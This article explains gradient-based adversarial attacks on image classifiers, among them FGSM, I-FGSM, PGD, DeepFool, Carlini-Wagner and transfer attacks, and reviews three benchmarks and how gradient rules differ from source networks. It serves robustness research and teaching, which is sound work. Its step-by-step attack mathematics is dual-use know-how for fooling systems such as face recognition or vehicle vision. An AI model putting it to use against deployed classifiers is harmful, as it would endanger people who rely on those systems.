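# Gradient-based adversarial attacks: the gradient rule and the source network

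## What is a gradient-based attack on an image classifier?

A gradient-based adversarial attack alters an image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. The attacker computes how the network's error measure changes with each pixel and uses the result to decide which pixels to brighten and which to darken. Researchers run such attacks to test how reliable a classifier is, but someone could also use them to cause a face-recognition system or a self-driving car to make a mistake.

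The choice of gradient rule and source network defines a gradient-based attack. The gradient rule is the procedure that determines where to take gradients, how to combine them and how to turn them into a change to the image. The source network supplies the gradients. It can be the classifier under attack, called the target network, or a stand-in for it.

### From training to attack

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. In ImageNet, the photograph collection on which most of this research runs, the list has 1,000 labels. A typical input measures 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The last layer of the network produces one score per label. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the label with the highest logit is the prediction. The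 softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label $y$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) = -\log p_y .$$

A network that gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that image. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the numbers inside the network, called weights. The training algorithm computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, averages it over a batch of images, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It computes these derivatives in the backward pass, which starts at the loss and works back through the layers one at a time.

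An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead, so as to raise the loss. The backward pass runs as before, except that it continues past the first layer to the pixels. What comes out is the input gradient, $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value. A positive entry means that a small increase in that value raises the loss. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

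$$\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y) \approx \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} .$$

Each term in the sum may be tiny, but there are 150,528 of them, and the attacker can give every $\delta_i$ the same sign as its derivative so that every term raises the loss. Random noise of the same size gives terms of both signs, which mostly cancel. The approximation gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point, so most attacks take several small steps and recompute the gradient at each.

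### The budget

With no limit on the change, the attacker could simply swap the picture for another one. The usual statement of the problem, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, also adopt, therefore asks for the image with the highest loss inside a ball around the original:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon .$$

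The radius ε is the perturbation budget, and what it limits depends on the norm. Under the L∞ norm, ε is the most that any single pixel value can change. A budget of 16/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or about 6% of the range. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so ε limits the combined change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few values. An L2 budget of 5 would allow 25 values to change from 0 to 1, or all 150,528 values to change by about 3.3/255 each.

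Raising the loss does not always change the label. As long as the correct label has a probability above one half (a loss below about 0.69), no other label can outrank it. Once its probability falls below 1/1,000 (a loss above about 6.9), some other label must outrank it. Between these values, the prediction depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. An attack is also not guaranteed to find the highest loss in the ball, because the loss of a deep network has many local peaks. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the budget may still contain a misclassified image that this rule did not reach.

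### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack the source network and the target network are the same. The attacker has the target's weights and can compute its input gradient directly. In a transfer attack the attacker crafts the image on a source network and then presents it, unchanged, to a different target whose gradients are out of reach. (Attackers who can send queries to the target have further methods, which search for a misclassified image using the scores or labels that come back. A transfer attack needs no queries.)

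Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs one chosen wrong label $t$. In its simplest form, a targeted attack lowers $\mathcal{L}(f(x'), t)$ instead of raising the loss for $y$. Targeted attacks are harder because many directions, including some random ones, lead out of the correct class, but only particular directions lead into a given other class.

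Most source and target networks belong to one of two families. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. Each layer processes the previous layer's output, so later layers respond to larger regions of the image. ResNet-50, the CNN most often used as a source, also has skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output.

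A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector. The common version uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a 224 × 224 image. Attention layers then mix the vectors in proportions that depend on the image, so any patch can affect any other from the first layer on. An attacker can compute an input gradient for both families, but the backward pass goes through quite different operations in each.

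### Discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect in deep networks and named adversarial examples. They looked for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that made the network assign a chosen label, whereas the version above fixes the size of the change and maximises the loss. An exact solution was too hard to compute, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen label. This worked on every image they tried. In their best-known pictures, AlexNet, an early ImageNet CNN, labels a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

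Szegedy and colleagues also tested the altered images on networks that had not been used to make them. Two of their networks were small, fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, one with hidden layers of 100 units and the other with hidden layers of 200. Images made using the larger network caused an error rate of 20.3% in the smaller one, compared with 6.6% in the opposite direction. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a bigger distortion than either attack used, caused no errors in either network. The attacks therefore carried over only partly, and how much depended on which network was the source. Szegedy and colleagues also reported carry-over between networks with disjoint training sets. None of their MNIST networks was convolutional, and they had only a first qualitative impression for CNNs.

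In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions, not because of nonlinearity and overfitting, as early explanations had claimed. They used this to explain why the same altered image can fool different architectures. They also developed a much faster, single-step attack from this idea, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

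Papernot and colleagues (2016) turned transfer into a method of attack, in which the attacker crafts the image on a stand-in network and then uses it on a target whose weights are secret. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) attributes the later surge of interest in transfer to this use. By 2026, Wang and colleagues had collected more than a hundred transfer attacks.

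### Three benchmarks

The inventors of these attacks tested them on different networks, used different budgets and compared them with different attacks, so the success rates in the original papers are hard to compare. Much of the evidence about gradient rules and source networks comes from three later studies that re-ran many attacks under common conditions.

Wang and colleagues craft their adversarial images on ResNet-50 unless they state otherwise. They test the images on four CNNs (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. Their step size is 1.6/255, so the ten steps of an untargeted attack can change a pixel by at most 16/255, which is the full budget.

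The second benchmark, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2026), covers 23 attacks and 11 defences. Its main comparison also uses ResNet-50 as the source. The number of steps varies with the type of rule, because Zhao and colleagues found that rules that accumulate past gradients peak within about ten steps and can then get worse, while other rules need more steps to converge. By five measures of image quality, almost all the transfer attacks were easier to see than PGD, the plain method of repeated gradient steps, even though every attack had the same L∞ budget, ε.

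Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built the third benchmark, TA-Bench, in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. It varies the source network far more than the other two do. Each of ten networks (five CNNs, four transformers and MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention in the usual sense) serves as the source in turn, with the other nine as targets. TA-Bench also keeps each target's own pre-processing, such as resizing and cropping, which many earlier papers had left out. This makes the attacker's task a little harder. In attacks using simple repeated steps on ResNet-50, the targets' average accuracy was 86.16% without pre-processing and 87.79% with it.

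| Benchmark | Source networks | Images | Budget | Steps | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly ResNet-50 | 1,000 | L∞, 16/255 | 10 (300 if targeted) | Success rate; higher means a stronger attack |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-50 in the main comparison | 5,000 | L∞, 16/255 | 10 or 50, by type of rule | Success rate; higher means a stronger attack |
| Li and colleagues | Ten, in turn | 5,000 | L∞, 8/255, or L2, 5 | 100 | Target's remaining accuracy; lower means a stronger attack |

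TA-Bench's numbers cannot be compared directly with those from the other two studies because its L∞ budget is half as large. All three studies use ImageNet, and in most of their comparisons the source and target were trained on the same images. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. The results therefore describe transfer between architectures much better than transfer to a company's private classifier with unknown training data. Zhao and colleagues also tested Google's commercial image-recognition service, but with only 100 images per attack.

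### What a success rate counts

For an untargeted attack on $N$ images, Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues define the success rate as the share of altered images that the target misclassifies:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_n) \neq y_n\big] .$$

This formula does not include the original image $x_n$, so an image that the target misclassified before the attack and still misclassifies afterwards counts as a success for the attack.

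An attack's success rate can include many errors that the network already makes on unaltered images. Zhao and colleagues selected images that their four standard CNNs classify correctly, but their defences misclassify some of them. One defence, labelled FD, uses adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images so that it resists them. FD classifies 81.4% of the unaltered images correctly and misclassifies the other 18.6%. PGD's success rate against FD is also 18.6%, the same as if the attack had left the images unchanged. Their ViT classifies 94.7% of the unaltered images correctly, so up to 5.3 points of PGD's 21.2% success rate against it may be errors it already made.

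The same thing happened in the first transfer experiments. One of the linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues used misclassified 21.2% of its training images before any attack. It misclassified 21.1% of the images crafted on their 100-unit network, so the attack probably did not transfer to it, although the 21.1% looks like moderate transfer on its own.

Li and colleagues test only on images that every target classifies correctly at the start, which keeps the targets' existing errors out of the success rate. With that filter, the remaining accuracy is 100% minus the success rate. They still prefer to report accuracy, because a later researcher who adds a new target would otherwise have to select the images again. Wang and colleagues include no row for unaltered images in their tables of success rates, so a reader cannot subtract the existing errors. These errors matter most when success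 rates are low and when the targets are robust, since robust targets tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. They matter much less for targeted attacks, which succeed only when the target assigns the one chosen label, because an image that was already misclassified will seldom have had that label.

Some papers use the fooling rate instead, which Gu and colleagues define as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of altered images that the source misclassifies and $Q$ is the number of those that the target also misclassifies. This measure excludes altered images that fail to fool the source. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, 500 of them fool the source, and 400 of those also fool the target. The fooling rate is 80%. If the target classifies the other 500 images correctly, the success rate is 40%.

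## What belongs to the rule, and what to the source network?

Researchers publish changes to either the gradient rule or the source network as new "attacks". For example, one method only adds momentum to the steps, while another only retrains the source network. Working out how much each part contributes requires first identifying which part a given method changes.

### A template with nine slots

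Gu and colleagues write a transfer attack as a single maximisation problem with places for an image transformation, a loss and a source network. Writing out the steps that solve this problem shows more places where methods can differ. Starting from the original image, $x'_0 = x$, each step computes

$$g_t = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_k\Big[\ell\big(f_k(T_i(x'_t)),\, y\big)\Big],$$

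$$m_t = M(m_{t-1},\, g_t), \qquad x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x'_t + \alpha\,\phi(m_t)\big).$$

The attacker makes $N$ versions of the current image, $T_1(x'_t), \dots, T_N(x'_t)$, runs each through $K$ source networks and computes the loss $\ell$. The backward pass $B_k$ of network $f_k$ returns one number per pixel value, normally the input gradient, and $g_t$ is the average of what the backward passes return. $M$ combines this average with what the attack has kept from earlier steps. Then $\phi$ turns the result into a step, $\alpha$ sets its size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings the image back inside the budget.

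I-FGSM, the iterative version of FGSM, uses the simplest option in every rule slot. The table lists that option for each slot, a simple default for the source, and one alternative.

| Side | Slot | Plain choice | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Points at which the attack takes gradients ($T_i$) | The current image | Randomly resized and padded copies (the diverse inputs method, DI) |
| Rule | Loss ($\ell$) | Cross-entropy | The logit of the chosen label, in a targeted attack |
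| Rule | Memory ($M$) | None | Momentum, which adds a fraction of the accumulated earlier gradients |
| Rule | Map from gradient to step ($\phi$) | Sign | Sign times a weight that depends on the gradient's size |
| Rule | Return to the budget ($\Pi_\varepsilon$) | Clip each pixel value | Pass the excess on to surrounding pixels |
| Source | Architecture | ResNet-50 | A vision transformer |
| Source | Training | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
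| Source | Backward pass ($B_k$) | The true derivative | Linear backpropagation (LinBP), which ignores certain nonlinear units on the way back |
| Source | Number of networks ($K$) | One | ResNet-50 and VGG-16 together |

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the source as any model whose parameters the attacker can access. An attacker with this access can replace, retrain or rewire the network, and so can change all four source slots even when the target is completely hidden.

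Some methods fit more than one slot. The translation-invariant method (TI) averages gradients over shifted copies of the image, which is a choice of points. Its inventors approximate this average by smoothing a single gradient with a fixed kernel, which is a change to the map. Li and colleagues use the shifted copies because they found them more effective. Both versions belong to the rule, so the overlap doesn't affect the division between rule and source network.

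Results for "PI-FGSM" describe different attacks in different benchmarks. Wang and colleagues use the abbreviation for the patch-wise attack, which passes excess change on to surrounding pixels. Zhao and colleagues use it for a momentum method with a look-ahead step, as do Li and colleagues.

### Three classifications that disagree

The three benchmarks each sort attacks into classes and use the terms "surrogate" and "substitute" for the source network. Wang and colleagues have six classes, Zhao and colleagues five, and Li and colleagues four.

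| Method | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Gradient-based | Gradient stabilization | Input augmentation and optimizer |
| DI | Input transformation | Input augmentation | Input augmentation and optimizer |
| Variance tuning | Gradient-based | Input augmentation | Gradient computation |
| Losses on intermediate layers | Advanced objective | Feature disruption | Gradient computation |
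| Skip gradient method (SGM) | Model-related | Surrogate refinement | Gradient computation |
| Retraining the source | Model-related | Surrogate refinement | Substitute model training |
| Several separate networks | Ensemble-based | No class | No class |
| Training a generator | Generation-based | Generative modeling | Generative modeling |

Each classification puts variance tuning, which corrects the current gradient using gradients from random nearby points, in a different class. This affects how effective it appears, because a method's class largely determines what researchers compare it with. In a comparison of gradient methods, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 52.7% for variance tuning with momentum and 38.3% for momentum alone, although variance tuning computes many more gradients per step.

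Zhao and colleagues treat the nearby points as noisy copies of the image and compare variance tuning with DI. In attacks from Inception-v3 on ResNet-50, variance tuning with 20 copies had a success rate of 68.62%, slightly above the 65.38% for DI with one copy. With 20 copies, DI reached 76.46%. Li and colleagues built a baseline that averages the gradients of the same number of noisy copies, and it lowered the targets' accuracy further than variance tuning did. The averaging therefore probably explains most of variance tuning's benefit, which supports Zhao and colleagues' decision to class it with DI.

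SGM changes the backward pass so that more of the gradient comes through a network's skip connections. Wang and colleagues group it with methods that retrain the source network, as do Zhao and colleagues. Li and colleagues separate methods that require training from those that work on an already trained network, so they put SGM in the same class as variance tuning, which they label "DNN-specific". That label fits SGM, which needs skip connections, but not variance tuning, which works on any network that supplies a gradient.

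Part of the disagreement comes from the sorting criterion. Zhao and colleagues assign each attack to one class, based on the technique its original paper claimed as the key contribution. This keeps the classes separate but carries over any mistake in that claim. Li and colleagues found such a mistake likely for variance tuning and two other methods, because simple averaging over modified copies could match or exceed their gains.

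Other classifications also disagree. The attacks MIG and TAIG both use integrated gradients, which accumulate gradients along a path between two images. Wang and colleagues classify MIG as gradient-based and TAIG as an advanced objective, while Gu and colleagues put TAIG under data augmentation. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places MIG among attacks on features that models share. Its "gradient editing" class includes both momentum and a method that alters gradients inside vision transformers. *Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) adopts Zhao and colleagues' split but lists the paper that introduced variance tuning under both gradient stabilization and input enhancement.

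### A test for the boundary

A two-part test separates the rule from the source network more consistently. A method belongs to the rule if it runs unchanged on any differentiable classifier and doesn't alter that classifier's derivative. The rule therefore includes the choice of images and loss, and anything done to the gradient after the backward pass. Changes inside the backward pass belong to the source network.

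Momentum, DI, variance tuning and both attacks with integrated gradients pass, because they need only true gradients at the current image or at modified copies of it.

Input transformations look harder to classify at first, because one could treat the transformation as an extra first layer of the network. Gu and colleagues explain that the scale-invariant method was introduced this way, under the name "model augmentation". The same question arises for OPS, which has the highest average success rate in Wang and colleagues' comparison of input transformations (91.2%, against 76.4% for the runner-up). They describe it as applying transformation operators, with random perturbations, to the source model. If the operators act on the image before it enters the network, OPS passes the test and its lead belongs to the rule, but if they change the network's own layers, the lead belongs to the source.

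Losses on intermediate layers belong to the rule, although their best setting depends on the source network. The attacker differentiates such a loss exactly, and Li and colleagues ran seven of these methods on all ten of their source networks. But the attacker has to choose the layer for each architecture. Zhao and colleagues got the best results from a middle block of layers and much worse ones from the last block.

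In the ensemble class, the number and choice of networks belong to the source, while the method of combining their gradients belongs to the rule. SVRE, for instance, uses the differences between the networks' gradients to correct their average. It needs only a true gradient from each network, and Gu and colleagues list it as an optimisation technique.

### Altered backward passes

SGM fails both parts of the test because it cannot run on VGG-19, which has no skip connections, and it does not return the true derivative. Several related methods are also limited to certain architectures. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, PNA, which blocks the gradient through attention, runs on only four of the ten sources, all transformers. ConBP, which needs a particular nonlinear unit, runs on three CNNs.

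LinBP shows why the test needs its second part. Li and colleagues ran it on all ten source networks, so it would count as a rule if the test only required portability. But LinBP changes how the backward pass treats the ReLU, a unit that outputs $\max(0, u)$. For a negative $u$, a small change in $u$ leaves the output at zero, so the true derivative is 0, but LinBP uses 1, as if the unit were not there.

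For example, the functions $x$ and $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ are equal for every $x$, and their derivative is 1. LinBP gives 1 for the first function but 2 for the second. It replaces the derivative of each ReLU with 1, and the two minus signs in the second term cancel, so each term contributes 1. In a network with many inputs, such errors differ from pixel to pixel, so they change the gradient's direction as well as its length.

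Two networks that always give the same outputs can therefore get different attacks from LinBP. True derivatives of the output do not have this problem, because they depend only on the function that the network computes. Gu and colleagues describe this property, called implementation invariance, as an advantage of integrated gradients when source and target have different architectures. (Losses on intermediate layers lack it too, because they depend on how the network divides up its work.)

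Methods that alter the backward pass are the borderline case. Retraining the source produces a new network with its own outputs and its own true derivative, whereas LinBP changes only the backward pass and leaves the weights and every prediction the same. Using LinBP in a white-box attack therefore doesn't change the target, which is a fair argument for calling it a rule.

The argument for the source network's side is stronger, because LinBP requires access to the layers and leaves all five rule slots free. Li and colleagues combined SGM and LinBP with plain I-FGSM steps and with a much stronger rule made of five techniques. A result labelled "SGM" therefore always reflects some rule as well. Wang and colleagues use momentum steps by default for attacks of this class, while Zhao and colleagues implement each attack with only its core technique.

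Zhao and colleagues also applied the changes from SGM and LinBP in the forward pass, which makes each an ordinary change to the network. They report that LinBP's change raised the success rate against DenseNet-121 from 79.6% with the original source to 98.1%. The source's accuracy on the test images stayed at 100%, and the measured distance between its outputs and the target's did not change at the reported precision. Two sources can therefore have the same accuracy and measured similarity to the target but differ greatly in attack success.

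Altering the backward pass can also make a step along the gradient's sign lower the source's loss, because some of the signs can be wrong for the source. With the true gradient, a small enough step is guaranteed to raise that loss unless the gradient is zero. An attacker who wants to fool a different network may accept losing this guarantee.

### Attacks that train a generator

Attacks that train a generator need a place of their own because they do not run the update on each image. The attacker trains a second network, $G_\theta$, to produce the altered image or the change to it. In the version that produces the change, training solves

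$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x + G_\theta(x)),\, y\big),$$

where $f$ is the source network. The backward pass still goes through the source to the image, but it continues into the generator's weights $\theta$, and training averages over many images. At attack time there is no loss, gradient or repeated step. One forward pass through the generator and a clip to the budget give the altered image. The attacker also has choices with no slot in the template, such as the generator's architecture and training images. One attack that Wang and colleagues cover, CDTP, can train on paintings or cartoons and then attack ImageNet photographs. The template's methods can reappear inside training, which is why Jin and colleagues list GE-AdvGAN both as a generative attack and under gradient editing.

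Generators also look stronger in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark than in Li and colleagues'. With ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255, Zhao and colleagues report that the generator attack GAPF fooled their ViT on 72.5% of images, compared with 36.9% for DI. Li and colleagues used ResNet-152 and a budget of 8/255. GAPF was the best generator they tested, but it left the targets with an average accuracy of 52.91%, compared with 31.14% for their five-technique rule. The two results do not contradict each other, because the budgets and sources differ and Zhao and colleagues tested each technique alone.

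## How is a gradient turned into a change to the image?

The template uses a map $\phi$ to turn the input gradient into a step and a projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ to bring the result back into the budget. Together, they determine how far each pixel value moves, since the gradient does not specify this. Most gradient rules are variations on a few standard choices of $\phi$ and $\Pi_\varepsilon$.

### One step

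Let $g$ be the input gradient at the original image. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. Under this linear approximation, the best single step is the $\delta$ that maximizes this sum within the budget, and it depends on the norm used to measure the budget.

Under the L∞ norm, each $\delta_i$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. Each term is therefore largest when $\delta_i$ uses the whole $\varepsilon$ and has the same sign as $g_i$:

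$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{increase} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| .$$

This is FGSM, and Goodfellow and colleagues derived it in this way. Under the L2 norm the pixel values share one budget. The sum equals the length of $\delta$ times the length of $g$ times the cosine of the angle between them, so the best step points along the gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad \text{increase} = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2 .$$

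The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this step Fast Gradient L2. It also lists Fast Gradient L∞, which instead divides the gradient by the size of its largest entry. Despite its name, this method does not give the best step under the L∞ norm.

Take an image with three pixel values, a gradient of $(0.5, -0.1, 0.02)$ and a cap of 0.1 on each change.

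| Step | Change | Largest single change | Increase in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.062 |
| Gradient direction, scaled to the cap | (0.1, −0.02, 0.004) | 0.1 | 0.052 |
| Gradient direction, at the sign step's L2 length | (0.170, −0.034, 0.007) | 0.170 | 0.088 |
| The same step after clipping to the cap | (0.1, −0.034, 0.007) | 0.1 | 0.054 |

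The sign step raises the linearised loss more than the scaled gradient does because it also changes the two values with small derivatives by the full cap. A step along the gradient with the same L2 length as the sign step raises the linearised loss much more, but it exceeds the cap on the first value, and after clipping it raises the loss less than the sign step does. No change within the cap can raise the linearised loss by more than 0.062.

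For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, the sign step gives the highest loss possible within the budget. This is because the loss depends on the image only through a weighted sum of its pixel values, and the sign step moves that sum as far as possible in the wrong direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the digits after a change of this size because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. At the same budget, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, although the sign step is only an approximation for such a network.

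### Many small steps

On a curved loss, $g$ describes the slope only at the starting point. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single long step with many short ones and recomputed the gradient before each:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x'_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x'_t), y))\big\} .$$

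In the basic iterative method, which most later papers call I-FGSM, the step size $\alpha$ is how far each pixel value moves per step. If a value has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, clipping returns it to the nearest allowed value. Clipping also keeps every value within the range an image file can store.

An L2 budget needs a different projection. If the total change is longer than $\varepsilon$, the attacker scales the whole change down to length $\varepsilon$. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) gives an iteration with L2-normalised steps that clips only to keep pixel values valid, so the number and length of the steps limit the total change.

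A loss with two pixel changes, $a$ and $b$, shows what a single step can miss. Suppose the loss rises by

$$a + 0.3b - 10ab,$$

with a cap of 0.1 on each. At the start the derivatives are 1 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$, so FGSM raises both to 0.1. The linear approximation predicts an increase of 0.13, but the product term takes away 0.1 and leaves 0.03. The derivative for $b$ is really $0.3 - 10a$, which turns negative once $a$ passes 0.03. By then $b$ should be going down. I-FGSM with a step size of 0.02 picks this up at its third step.

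| Attack | $a$ | $b$ | Increase in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| I-FGSM, 2 steps | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| I-FGSM, 3 steps | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.054 |
| I-FGSM, 5 steps | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.114 |
| I-FGSM, 9 steps | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.170 |

The final point is the highest within the budget. From the sixth step on, each update would push $a$ past 0.1, so clipping returns it to 0.1 while $b$ continues to fall. Five steps of 0.02 add up to the 0.1 cap, but more are needed here because $b$ moves the wrong way for the first two.

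Step size is therefore a compromise, because short steps follow the curve more closely but require more gradient computations. If the steps add up to less than $\varepsilon$, the attack cannot use its whole budget. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1/255 of the brightness range per step and chose the number of steps by a rule of thumb, which gives 20 steps for a budget of 16/255.

They compared the two attacks on Inception-v3 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at a budget of 2/255, but raising the budget to 32/255 reduced it little further. Above 32/255, accuracy fell towards zero at 128/255, where people can't recognise the picture either. I-FGSM reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every budget below 48/255. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, when ResNet-50 is both the source and the target, FGSM fools it on 49.2% of images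 and ten steps of I-FGSM fool it on 99.6%.

### Starting from a random point

I-FGSM starts from the original image, so every run climbs towards the same peak in the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the same update but started from a random point inside the budget, and called the method projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Because the start is random, the attacker can run PGD several times and keep the best result for each image. A pixel value may need to travel up to $2\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, since it can start at the wrong end of its range.

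Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The local maxima of the loss that it reached were far apart, and the changes to the image that led to them were nearly at right angles to each other. Some maxima lay in directions in which the gradient at the original image predicts a lower loss, so a short step along that gradient does not lead towards them. Yet the loss was very similar at all the maxima, and none was far above the rest.

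Extra steps and restarts brought moderate gains. The table shows the accuracy of two adversarially trained networks under attack. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs, each with one of ten labels.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
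| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

Someone who tested the CIFAR-10 network only with FGSM would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

### The smallest change that works

FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD fix the budget and search for the highest loss within it. Other rules search for the smallest change that alters the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did in the first experiments. These rules give a distance for each image, and the share of images with a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ is the success rate for a budget of $\varepsilon$. One run therefore gives the success rate for every budget.

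Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used the gradient to estimate where the boundary between two labels lies. Suppose a two-label classifier outputs a single score $f(x)$ and its sign determines the label. The boundary is where $f$ equals zero. DeepFool replaces $f$ with its linear approximation, $f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot r$, and takes the shortest step $r$ that makes this zero:

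$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_2^2}\,\nabla f(x) .$$

The length of the step is $|f(x)| / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_2$. If the score is 0.05 and its gradient is again $(0.5, -0.1, 0.02)$, the step is about $(-0.096, 0.019, -0.004)$, with a length of 0.098. This step lands exactly on the boundary of a linear classifier but usually misses a curved one, so DeepFool recomputes the score and gradient at the new point and steps again until the label changes. Because the steps tend to converge on the boundary, the attacker then enlarges the total change by 2% to cross it.

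With more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each of the other labels and steps towards the nearest boundary. An L∞ version replaces the gradient with its sign and the L2 length with the sum of the absolute derivatives. In the example, it changes every pixel value by 0.081. Neither version is guaranteed to find the smallest change, because each step uses only local information.

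On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet CNN, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison exaggerates the difference. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM the same budget for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so it changed easily fooled images far more than necessary. They also measured the changes in L2, although FGSM is designed for L∞. Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack is a fairer comparison because it also looks for a small L2 change. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes were about a quarter smaller than L-BFGS's, and it took 0.22 seconds per image instead of more than 7.

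Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the L-BFGS attack's general form, a weighted sum of distance and loss, but changed the loss and the optimiser. Their L2 attack for a chosen label $t$ minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1) .$$

The second term penalises the margin by which the highest other logit exceeds the logit of $t$. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty disappears once $t$ has the highest logit, and the optimiser then only reduces the distance. A larger $\kappa$ requires the logit of $t$ to exceed every other logit by a margin. Carlini and Wagner used this setting for attacks meant to transfer to another network.

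The constant $c$ sets how much the label matters compared with the distance. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ that works.

The optimiser adjusts $w$, not the pixels. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives pixel values between 0 and 1 and the attack needs no clip. Carlini and Wagner wanted to avoid clipping because it interferes with optimisers that use information from earlier steps. If the clip is put inside the loss instead, a value that has gone past the limit gets a derivative of zero and can stay stuck there.

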